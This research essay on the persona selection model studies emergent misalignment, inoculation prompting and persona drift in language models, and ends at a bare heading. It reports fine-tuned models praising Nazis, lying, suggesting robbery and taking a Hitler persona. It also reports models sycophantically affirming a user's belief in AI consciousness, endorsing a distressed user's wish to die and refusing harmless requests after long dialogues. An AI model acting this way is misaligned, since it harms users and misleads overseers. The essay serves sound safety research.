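The persona selection model is weaker than the claim that fine-tuning amounts to Bayesian conditioning, though the two are easy to confuse. Under the stronger claim, a fine-tuned network is still the same predictor as the base model. Fine-tuning has changed only its probabilities for who wrote the text, just as putting the training examples in the context would have.

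Some results fit this account well. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to reply as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so, so the description had served as evidence about how the character behaves. Training data, instructions and examples in the context also shift a model's activations along persona vectors, which suggests that fine-tuning and prompting act on the same representations.

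Other results don't fit the view that post-training conditions the network on dialogues, which should change how it predicts the Assistant and leave most other text alone. In the coin-flip test, the Assistant's preferences affected how Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message. When the model is given the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, outside any dialogue, it always changes the subject, which is not the most likely continuation of such a document. Some features, including ones for refusal, also appear only after post-training, though these new features made up less than 1 per cent of the features in one comparison.

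Marks and colleagues therefore call the conditioning view "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence". Their own model is easier to reconcile with these results, because the Assistant's traits could carry over into other text and a few new features could extend an existing character.

### What insecure code implies about its author

Neither version inherently favours the Assistant that developers intend. Training favours whichever character best predicts the training replies, and developers may not notice what those replies imply about the character.

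In the best-known example, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. Every reply contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for, and none mentioned it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was only 47.4 per cent. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

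Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. They trained one on the same requests with secure code in reply, and the other on the same insecure code but with users asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither model became broadly misaligned.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the mixture of training data and on the test. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the models were instructed to format their answers as Python strings, the rate was 25 per cent for GPT-4o and 43 per cent for GPT-4.1. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. It gave no misaligned answers to "I feel bored on a road trip",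 but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. If fine-tuning selects a character, it can evidently select different characters for different contexts.

Marks and colleagues suggest that someone who keeps inserting flaws into code could be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. A toy calculation shows how training might favour such characters. Suppose the Assistant is careful with a prior probability of 98.9 per cent, sarcastic with 1 per cent and malicious with 0.1 per cent. A careful character gives a bad answer 2 per cent of the time, a sarcastic one 40 per cent and a malicious one 50 per cent. After a run of bad answers, Bayes' rule gives these percentages:

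| Bad answers | Careful | Sarcastic | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 81.5 | 16.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 71.3 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 82.8 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 51.8 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 10.3 | 89.7 |

One bad answer is probably a mistake, but three are much better evidence of sarcasm, and a long run of them suggests malice. A sarcastic or malicious character would also give bad answers about medicine or money, so the misbehaviour spreads beyond code.

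The table leaves out an assistant who writes insecure code but is otherwise decent. Suppose this specialist has a prior of one in a million, because it is rare in human writing, and gives the bad answer 90 per cent of the time. It becomes more probable than the malicious character after 12 examples, and after 20 it has 99 per cent of the probability. Exact conditioning on thousands of examples would therefore produce narrow misbehaviour, unless the malicious character predicted the code almost equally well. The malicious character starts about 10 bits ahead, and after 6,000 examples it stays ahead only if the specialist gains less than 0.002 bits per example.

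Reuse therefore explains emergent misalignment more easily than exact Bayesian updating does. Training adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and the adjustments shrink once the loss is low, so training may stop well before it reaches the specialist. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches a generally misaligned solution more easily than a narrowly misaligned one.

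### The "toxic persona" feature

If fine-tuning selects a bad character, the network's representation of that character should become more active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this increase in GPT-4o. They first showed that a model can become broadly misaligned without training on bad code. They wrote 6,000 requests in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with wrong answers. Training on any of these sets had this effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

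The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 that had increased most after training on bad advice, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Wang and colleagues named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and in chat data it is active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

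Several of the other features concern sarcasm, which fits the toy calculation. Models trained on absurdly bad advice gave more satirical answers than models trained on subtly bad advice, and their feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active.

Wang and colleagues chose these features for their effect on misalignment, so it is no surprise that the features control it. The finding that so many of them represent kinds of speaker is more informative. But the researchers had trained the autoencoder on pre-training text, so their search favoured features learned before post-training.

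Reinforcement learning provides a different kind of evidence. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers in one area, it too became broadly misaligned, and its private reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number, so it conveys far less than a written reply. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. We would expect this if a bad character has a short description.

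Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the result to four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning had also weakened features for the model's identity as an assistant.

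### Old bird names and a 19th-century outlook

The selected character doesn't have to be harmful. In a later study, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are now out of use. The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, giving the number of US states as 38, for instance. None of the training answers mentioned politics or dates. A speaker who uses those names is probably from that period, and the model seems to have generalised from the speaker to the period.

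Betley and colleagues reported a much weaker effect in open-weight models. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) strengthened it in two small ones, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b. They put the name Michael before each request to name a bird. After the models trained on 600 examples that gave old bird names, at most 10 per cent of their answers to Michael's general questions had a 19th-century outlook. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which users with other names received bird names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 72 per cent in Qwen and 77 per cent in Gemma, and stayed low for other users.

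Counting the evidence would not predict this, because 20,000 modern answers should make a 19th-century Assistant less likely. Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on regression. If every example contains both a bird question and Michael's name, either could account for the old bird names, and a penalty on large weights favours attributing them to the question. The added examples show that bird questions alone don't lead to old bird names, so the regression has to attribute those to Michael's name instead.

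This kind of regression gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with a bell-curve prior on each weight, so it is still conditioning. But its hypotheses are about which part of the input matters, not about who is speaking. The same effect appeared in an image classifier, which has no personas. The researchers marked images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and labelled them all as 7. When they also included unmarked images of those digits with correct labels, the classifier mistook other marked digits for a 7 in 60.5 per cent of cases, up from 9.8 per cent without them.

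The regression explains when the models learn the link between Michael and the old names, but not why the old names lead them to give 19th-century answers to other questions. For that to happen, the models must already associate the names with a kind of speaker, or at least with a period.

### The same answers, given on request

If training on bad answers affects a model because of what they imply about the Assistant, then changing the request should change the effect. In the toy calculation, suppose the user asks for flawed code and all three characters are equally likely to supply it. Each example then leaves the odds unchanged, and the careful character keeps its probability of 98.9 per cent. Inoculation prompting tests this prediction by adding an instruction to the training examples that requests the unwanted behaviour. Developers keep the replies the same and remove the instruction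 after training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with one of four added instructions:

- a general one, "You are a malicious, evil assistant";
- a specific one, which said that the model's code often has a subtle error;
- a placebo with similar wording, which said only that the model writes code for users;
- a meaningless string of characters.

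The general and specific instructions greatly reduced emergent misalignment, but the placebo and the meaningless string did not. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model had merely tied its misbehaviour to whatever text came first, because then all four would have worked. The models trained with the general instruction still wrote insecure code without it, so they had learned the task but not the wider misbehaviour.

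Tan and colleagues also found that a model became misaligned when trained to express harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the same "malicious, evil" instruction to the training examples substantially reduced the misalignment. They suggest that the model treats the odd tastes as a sign of ill intent, and that the instruction accounts for that intent.

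They also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on judging anyone's intent. If an instruction already makes a reply likely, the loss on that reply is low, so training changes the model much less. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it prevented the model from learning that behaviour, which supports this explanation. The two explanations are hard to separate, because Bayes' rule also implies that a reply is evidence against a character only to the extent that the character was unlikely to give it.

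If training were exact Bayesian conditioning, inoculation would be very fragile. Suppose the malicious character supplied the requested code 96 per cent of the time and the careful one 95 per cent. Each flawed reply would then favour the malicious character by 0.015 bits, which over 6,000 replies adds up to about 90 bits, far more than the prior could offset. Since inoculation works on datasets of this size, either the two characters supply the code at almost exactly the same rate or training doesn't add up small differences as Bayes' rule would.

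Later tests also showed that inoculation can leave the bad character available. Dubiński and colleagues revisited one of Betley's original controls, a model trained on insecure code requested for legitimate purposes. In GPT-4.1, misalignment was near zero on ordinary questions but rose to 7.1 per cent when the questions had a classroom framing like the one used in training. GPT-4o showed hardly any increase.

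Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same format as the 90 answers. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, most of these models gave that name at most 1 per cent of the time, but with it the rate was close to 100 per cent. Many also gave the name when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

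The persona selection model can explain why the original instruction brings the character back, since the language model learned that the two go together. The theory has more trouble explaining why the character also returns under the opposite instruction, which should make it less likely. The language model seems to have responded to the wording rather than the meaning. By contrast, Tan and colleagues' placebo did not help, despite its similar wording. Meaning apparently affects whether a bad character becomes the default, but surface cues can still bring back one the language model has learned.

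### Which criticisms reach the persona explanation

In 2026 several papers questioned how large and how robust emergent misalignment is. Most studies have a second model score each answer, and count the answer as misaligned if its score falls below a cut-off, often 30 out of 100. The results therefore depend on which model does the scoring. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini gave 81 per cent of answers one of the two most extreme scores, compared with 39 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models' rankings of the answers had a correlation of 0.60.

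The cut-off seems to affect the direction of a result less than its size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested whether further training had reduced misalignment, applying five cut-offs between 20 and 40 to about half a million scored answers. At every cut-off, more than 96 per cent of the comparisons agreed in direction. Judges and cut-offs therefore affect the size of the reported effect, and make rates from different papers hard to compare, but they are irrelevant to whether a character causes it.

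*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the effect is real. The team fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and compared nearly all the results with control models trained on good answers to the same requests. The controls showed almost no misalignment.

They also found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in how much they deceived, flattered or abused users. This counts against the idea that the same bad character is behind every case. There could still be several bad characters, which would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that different training sets activate different features. But an explanation that allows a new character for each result predicts little. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection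 model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character explains all of the model's behaviour.

How quickly a misaligned model recovers can depend on the length of the training answers. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment of a GPT-4o model to 0.1 per cent with only about 120 examples of secure code, which suggests that the Assistant was still there and only needed selecting again. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found a similarly quick recovery in Qwen 2.5 14B. Forty examples of sound financial advice realigned the model, and a second round of bad advice then had little effect. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment itself,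 so their result weakens the argument from quick recovery but not the case that a bad character was involved.

A model's behaviour before fine-tuning also predicts part of the result. Zhang and colleagues compared how harmless pre-trained and fine-tuned models' answers to the same questions were, and found an average correlation of about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variation. This could mean that fine-tuning brings out characters the base model already had, or that it wears away safety training and exposes the base model's behaviour without selecting any character. Wang and colleagues' results count against the second explanation, because a version of GPT-4o with no safety training became about as misaligned after fine-tuning as the ordinary one.

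Some explanations of emergent misalignment don't involve selecting a character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes Wyse and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning makes a model follow instructions more readily and perceive hostile intent in them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages the network's ability to keep characters distinct. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in many assigned personas. If the Assistant still became harmful, the shift towards a bad character would not depend on that damage.

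The most direct challenge comes from Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained models on harmful answers in one of three subjects (medicine, finance or sport) and one of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread easily to other subjects but less easily to other tasks. A malicious character should be malicious in any task, so this is some evidence against the idea that the training changed the models' whole character. Part of the difference may be because some tasks offer fewer chances to do harm. A summary of a mathematical passage, for example, leaves little room for an answer that is harmful and still makes sense.

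Askin and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on artificial symbols, where each task had two acceptable kinds of answer. They first taught it to give one kind everywhere, then retrained it to give the other kind in a single subject and task. The change spread to other subjects, and spread further from tasks the network had learned well than from harder ones. This network had never seen a human character, so misbehaviour can spread widely without one. The traits that spread together are better evidence for characters, such as old bird names with 19th-century facts, or absurd advice with sarcasm.

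## Does a long conversation pull the model away from the Assistant?

Fine-tuning changes the character a chatbot starts with. A conversation doesn't change the weights, but each message adds text from which the model can infer a character, and much of that text is the model's own. If a small lapse made a worse character more likely, and that character then lapsed more often, any Assistant might turn bad in a long enough conversation. Probability theory shows that this rarely happens with an ideal predictor. Real chatbots don't meet the theory's conditions, and experiments have found them moving both away from the Assistant and towards it.

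### What an ideal predictor would do

Suppose a predictor keeps a probability p(c) for each character c, writes the whole text itself and updates by Bayes' rule as it goes. It draws the next token x with probability P(x) = Σ p(c) p(x | c), and the new probability of c is then p(c) p(x | c) / P(x). To find the average new probability, we multiply by the chance of each token and add up:

Σₓ P(x) × p(c) p(x | c) / P(x) = p(c) × Σₓ p(x | c) = p(c)

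P(x) cancels, and the probabilities that character c gives to all possible tokens sum to one. So each character's expected probability after the next token equals its current probability. This is the martingale property, and it also holds over thousands of tokens.

The probabilities do shift within individual texts, however. Falck and colleagues cite a theorem by Joseph Doob implying that they eventually stop changing in almost every run. If the characters keep writing distinguishable text, one of them ends up with nearly all the probability. A predictor that starts with 2 per cent on a bad character therefore settles on that character in about 2 per cent of its texts.

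The bad character could also become likely for a while and then fade, but this can't happen often. Suppose we stop each text as soon as the bad character's probability reaches 50 per cent. Stopping this way doesn't raise the average probability across texts, which is at most 2 per cent. If more than 4 per cent of texts had reached 50 per cent, they alone would push the average above 2 per cent. So the chance that a text ever reaches 50 per cent is at most 4 per cent, however long it is.

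### The Waluigi effect

The Waluigi effect, an argument from early 2023 named after the roguish counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi, leads to the opposite conclusion. A prompt that describes a polite chatbot also suggests a rebel who is only pretending to be polite. A polite reply fits both characters, so it never rules out the rebel, but one rude reply rules out the polite character for good. The model can therefore switch only from the polite character to the rebel, and in a long conversation it eventually will. Supporters pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which did not become friendly again after turning hostile.

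Polite replies are evidence against the bad character, even though they never rule it out. Suppose the bad character has a prior of 2 per cent and misbehaves in 10 per cent of its turns, while the good character never misbehaves. Out of 1,000 conversations, the bad character writes 20. After ten turns, about 13 of those 20 contain misbehaviour, and the other 7 are among the 987 conversations that contain none. Ten turns without misbehaviour therefore lower the probability of the bad character from 2 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

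| Clean turns so far | Probability of the bad character | Share of all conversations that have gone bad by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

The risk in each new turn falls as the clean turns accumulate, so the total never exceeds 2 per cent.

This reassurance doesn't apply to a character that behaves perfectly until some cue arrives. Before the cue, it writes the same text as the good character, so 1,000 clean turns would neither lower nor raise its probability, which would stay at 2 per cent.

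A short memory would also bring back much of the danger. If the model could see only the last ten turns, the probability of the bad character would never fall below 0.7 per cent, and the risk of misbehaviour would stay at about 0.07 per cent per turn. About half of conversations would then include misbehaviour within 1,000 turns. If the character stops pretending entirely after its first lapse, the last ten turns will always contain misbehaviour from then on, and the model can't recover. Current models can read far more than ten turns, but coding agents often replace the older part of a session with a summary, a process called compaction, and the summary may leave out much of the evidence of good behaviour.

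The argument also overstates how much one bad reply reveals, since even a good character may occasionally misbehave. If the good character misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of its turns, one lapse at the start raises the probability of the bad character from 2 to 67 per cent. Twenty clean turns then lower it to 20 per cent.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover real chatbots

In a real conversation, the user writes half of the messages. The average stays constant only if users write what the model expects, and a user who wants to bring out a villain will write something else. A bad character with a prior of 2 per cent needs 5.6 bits of evidence to reach even odds, so six messages that each supply one bit are enough. In the experiments that measured the crossover point N*, someone other than the model also chose the evidence.

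Developers also change how the program draws tokens. One common method, nucleus sampling, draws only from the most likely tokens, such as those that together make up 90 per cent of the probability. In the example above, the chance of misbehaviour in the first turn is 0.2 per cent. If misbehaviour has to begin with an unusual token, nucleus sampling would probably never select it. The model would still treat each clean turn as evidence for the good character, even though the sampling method had made a clean turn certain. The bad character's probability would then fall on average instead of staying constant.

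Post-training may also leave a model with probabilities that don't match any consistent set of characters, because reinforcement learning rewards good replies rather than accurate predictions. Even on coin flips, models' predictions depend on the order of the flips. Chlon and colleagues traced this to positional encoding, the part of the network that marks each token's position in the text.

A weaker guarantee does apply to any model that samples from its unaltered probabilities. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* that the differences between such a model's predictions and the tokens it draws have an expected sum of zero. In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the fluctuations around zero also closely matched the calculated size. But the theorem doesn't rule out persona drift. A model that became slightly ruder with every reply,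 whatever the user wrote, would still satisfy it, because the model's predictions would become ruder at the same rate.

### Which topics move the Assistant

The Assistant Axis, which runs from the average of many roles to the default Assistant, lets researchers measure drift as it happens. Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in conversations with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each pairing produced 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, emotional support and the philosophy of AI.

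In the coding and writing conversations, the models moved only slightly and stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In the emotional and philosophical conversations, all three drifted much further away, whichever model played the user.

The researchers then tried to predict each reply's position on the axis from the user message before it. The message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the model near the Assistant. It moved away when users pressed it to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience was like, requested prose in a particular voice or confided their distress.

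Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. The low figure for movement only weakly supports this, because movement also depends on the previous message, which the calculation left out. The high figure for position is more informative, but a user's tenth message about machine consciousness also reflects the nine before it. If the conclusion is right, drift would be closer to the inference of a predictor that expects speakers to change, and so gives recent text more weight, than to a slow accumulation of evidence about one fixed speaker.

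Some of this movement may be only a change of voice, since a reply to a grieving person should sound different from a reply about code. To test whether position also predicts harmful behaviour, Lu and colleagues had each model answer a harmless question in an assigned role and then gave it a harmful request. They combined 2,750 openings with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmful answers very rarely followed first replies near the Assistant's end.

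These correlations account for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation, so distance from the Assistant is a warning sign but not a reliable predictor. The researchers also produced that distance by assigning roles, so a model that has moved equally far during a conversation about grief may not be as likely to explain ransomware.

Lu and colleagues' case studies are closer to ordinary drift. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen hedged at first but later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Both models moved away from the Assistant as the conversation went on. Activation capping, which keeps activations within a normal range on the axis, prevented these replies, so the drift probably helped cause them. But the researchers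 selected these cases to illustrate the problem, and none of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model.

In another case, the model returned to the Assistant. Qwen, prompted to play a broker who arranges insider trading, answered several unethical requests in that role. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments. After enough of these, Qwen's activations moved back into the Assistant's range. When the user next asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. Under the Waluigi effect, the earlier misbehaviour should have permanently ruled out the Assistant.

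### Assigned characters fade towards the default

Researchers first measured drift in characters assigned by a prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. Some prompts described a character, and others set a rule, such as always replying in French. To track how well a copy followed its prompt, they went back to each round of the conversation, replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program.

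Across 200 pairs of prompts, the tested copy of the model followed its own instructions less and less over eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instructions, although it had seen only the partner's messages, not its prompt. The model had apparently picked up its partner's character from the context and applied it to itself.

The problem remained after two years of larger models. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They had each model play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott from *The Office*. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a trip to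 Lyon. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and added test questions there to compare answers after different amounts of conversation.

The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue, but more when the user asked for ordinary help. Style, knowledge of the character's background and consistency all declined. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's and towards those the same model gave with no assigned character. By the end, the researchers found 41 per cent fewer word patterns distinguishing the model with a character from the model without one than at the start. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some.

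As the dialogues went on, the models behaved increasingly like the default Assistant, rather than simply becoming incoherent. They had not run out of context, because the longest dialogue filled less than three quarters of its model's context window, and the system prompt stayed there throughout.

This return to the default made the models safer in one respect. Models playing a character at first refused fewer dangerous requests than the same models without one, but their refusal rate then rose towards the default. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered in character when a user asked at the start how to kill someone as painfully as possible, but refused after 102 rounds. The interviews also increased needless refusals. After 102 rounds, the same model refused to help stage a massacre for a television programme.

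So a long conversation can undo a harmful role as well as a helpful one, including a role the developer wants. For example, a model instructed to tutor by asking questions may gradually start giving answers, which is good behaviour for the default Assistant but not for this tutor.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off instead of growing without limit. They had small and medium-sized open models play customers who were shopping or booking flights, each with a stated goal. At every turn, they measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which also had the goal and the conversation so far.

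The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. To estimate where it would settle, they fitted the equation

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, and the average change is zero when the divergence equals −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, this value was 20.4 without reminders of the goal and 17.6 with them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The runs lasted only about eight to ten turns, and over so few turns random fluctuation alone can make b negative, since an unusually high measurement is likely to be followed by a lower one. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is also a problem, because Llama and GPT-4.1 write differently from the first turn. Much of the divergence may therefore be unrelated to drift, and the measure would miss any drift the two models shared.

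Much longer sessions give clearer evidence. For *ContextEcho* (2026), Ding, Yu and colleagues collected 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, most of them software engineering work. They copied the context at various points, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so the test did not affect the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and number of turns.

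For example, when asked about its favourite programming language after filler, a model typically answered that it had no preferences. After a real session, it might choose Python and explain why. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept the Assistant's usual manner. After the main test session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after filler.

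Across the 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. Compaction changed it by an average of only −0.03 points over 169 instances, so the shorter memory did not cause the deterioration one would expect from the Waluigi argument. Newer models still vary widely. In tests from September 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in between.

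These numbers depend heavily on the choice of judge. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average shift of 0.165 points in Claude Sonnet 5, but a panel of five judges disagreed even about the direction. The panel agreed better on which models shift more. The researchers also counted features such as hedging phrases and line breaks without using a judge, and these counts changed after real sessions too.

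The change was also fairly mild. The models still identified themselves as AI, and a developer might not mind if its Assistant says it likes Python. A model can become more like a talkative colleague while staying close to the Assistant on the axis, which may explain why coding appears to shift models here but kept them in place in Lu and colleagues' experiment. In the 23-model comparison, every model read a session that Claude had written, so the result concerns how models respond to an inherited transcript, not to their own earlier behaviour.

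A model's stated beliefs can change more sharply. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 per cent after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2 per cent on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. The models' choices of tools also changed, in line with their stated beliefs.

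### Models in conversation with models

When two chatbots talk, no human is there to bring the conversation back to an ordinary task. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or another model. The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then compared where the debates ended.

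Copies of the same model ended in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic, even when they had no opposing sides to argue. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, commented unusually often on the conversation itself. But the models did not generally adopt more and more extreme views.

When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67 per cent of the way towards its partner's usual end state, while Claude Haiku moved only 27 per cent. Both also moved in directions unrelated to their partner's usual state, so the result was not just an average of the two models' usual end states.

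The best-known example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic tested in conversation with itself in 2025. Ko and Geiping write that more than 90 per cent of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to sparse symbolic exchanges, a pattern that Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". One proposed explanation is that each copy responded to the other's warmth with slightly more warmth.

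The martingale property isn't guaranteed here, even though models wrote the whole text. Each copy receives the other's messages as if a user had written them, and few human users write like Claude, so the text differs from what either copy would have predicted. A consistent character can also change its mood over time, as a person at a party does, so a predictable ending needn't mean that a different character has taken over.

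### Evidence, attention or a strong default?

Drift has three main explanations. The first is that the model treats the text as evidence about who is speaking and updates on it. The second is that the model pays less attention to its early instructions as the conversation gets longer. The third is that post-training has made the Assistant such a strong default that the model returns to it from any other role.

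Li and colleagues proposed the explanation based on attention. A transformer divides a fixed total of attention among all earlier tokens. If it did so equally, a 100-token system prompt would receive 10 per cent in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1 per cent in a context of 10,000. Real attention is not equal, so Li and colleagues measured the prompt's share in LLaMA2-7B. In the example they plot, the share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply between turns.

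They note that this shows only that attention and the character decline together. They also artificially increased attention to the prompt, which gave a better balance between keeping the character and performing well than two other methods. But extra attention would probably strengthen any instruction, even if a lack of attention had not caused the drift.

The explanations make different predictions about an assigned character such as Lestat:

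| Explanation | After an interview in character | After equally long ordinary tasks | After equally long filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating on evidence | Holds or grows stronger | Fades if the tasks suit the Assistant better | Holds |
| Fading attention | Fades | Fades by the same amount | Fades |
| Return to a strong default | Fades towards the Assistant | Fades towards the Assistant | Fades towards the Assistant |
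| Observed by Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Fades towards the Assistant | Fades more, towards the Assistant | Not tested |

Updating on evidence does not easily explain why the character faded in the interviews, since a hundred rounds of questions to Lestat, with Lestat's answers, should leave little doubt about who is speaking. The difference between the two kinds of dialogue is hard to explain by fading attention, because it remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the number of tokens into account.

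A strong default explains where the models end up, but not why they take so long to get there. If the default is only a high prior, its influence should shrink as the context grows and evidence accumulates, so something else must weaken the evidence for Lestat. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the effect of the prompt. If so, the models would fall back on a strong default as their attention to the prompt fades.

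That combination doesn't explain why the default Assistant drifts. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, the models had no system prompt to forget, and they drifted away from the default character. In *ContextEcho*, real sessions changed the Assistant's manner more than filler of the same length did, so length alone can't be the cause. Sessions about unrelated work had a similar effect, which suggests that the models responded to the kind of conversation and not its particular history. This fits updating on evidence, if the evidence is about how a speaker in that kind of conversation usually talks.

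*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) also suggests that sycophancy may make drift worse, because training rewards replies that people like. This could explain much of Qwen's behaviour towards the user who believed it was conscious. A sycophantic Assistant would agree more as the user insisted more, while remaining the same persona. The remedy would then be to make the Assistant less sycophantic, since keeping the model closer to the existing Assistant would preserve the problem.

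Reminding the model of its instructions doesn't show which explanation is right, because a restated instruction is new evidence, is easy to attend to and counteracts the default. Researchers could test the explanations by applying the filler control from *ContextEcho* to assigned characters. They could give a model Lestat's system prompt, followed by an interview, a series of ordinary tasks or meaningless filler, all of the same length, and then ask the same questions. If Lestat faded just as much after filler, attention would be the likely cause. If he faded only after ordinary tasks, the model would be responding to evidence. Researchers could also replace Lestat's replies with the default Assistant's, to test whether small lapses in the model's earlier answers gradually bring the Assistant back.

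## When reward favours something other than a character

A model that drifts away from the Assistant usually still writes as another character. But reinforcement learning could produce behaviour that belongs to no character, because it strengthens whatever scores well, even if nobody in the training text behaved that way. Reusing a familiar character may often be the simplest way to score well, but that depends on what developers reward.

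### Simulator, router or hidden agent

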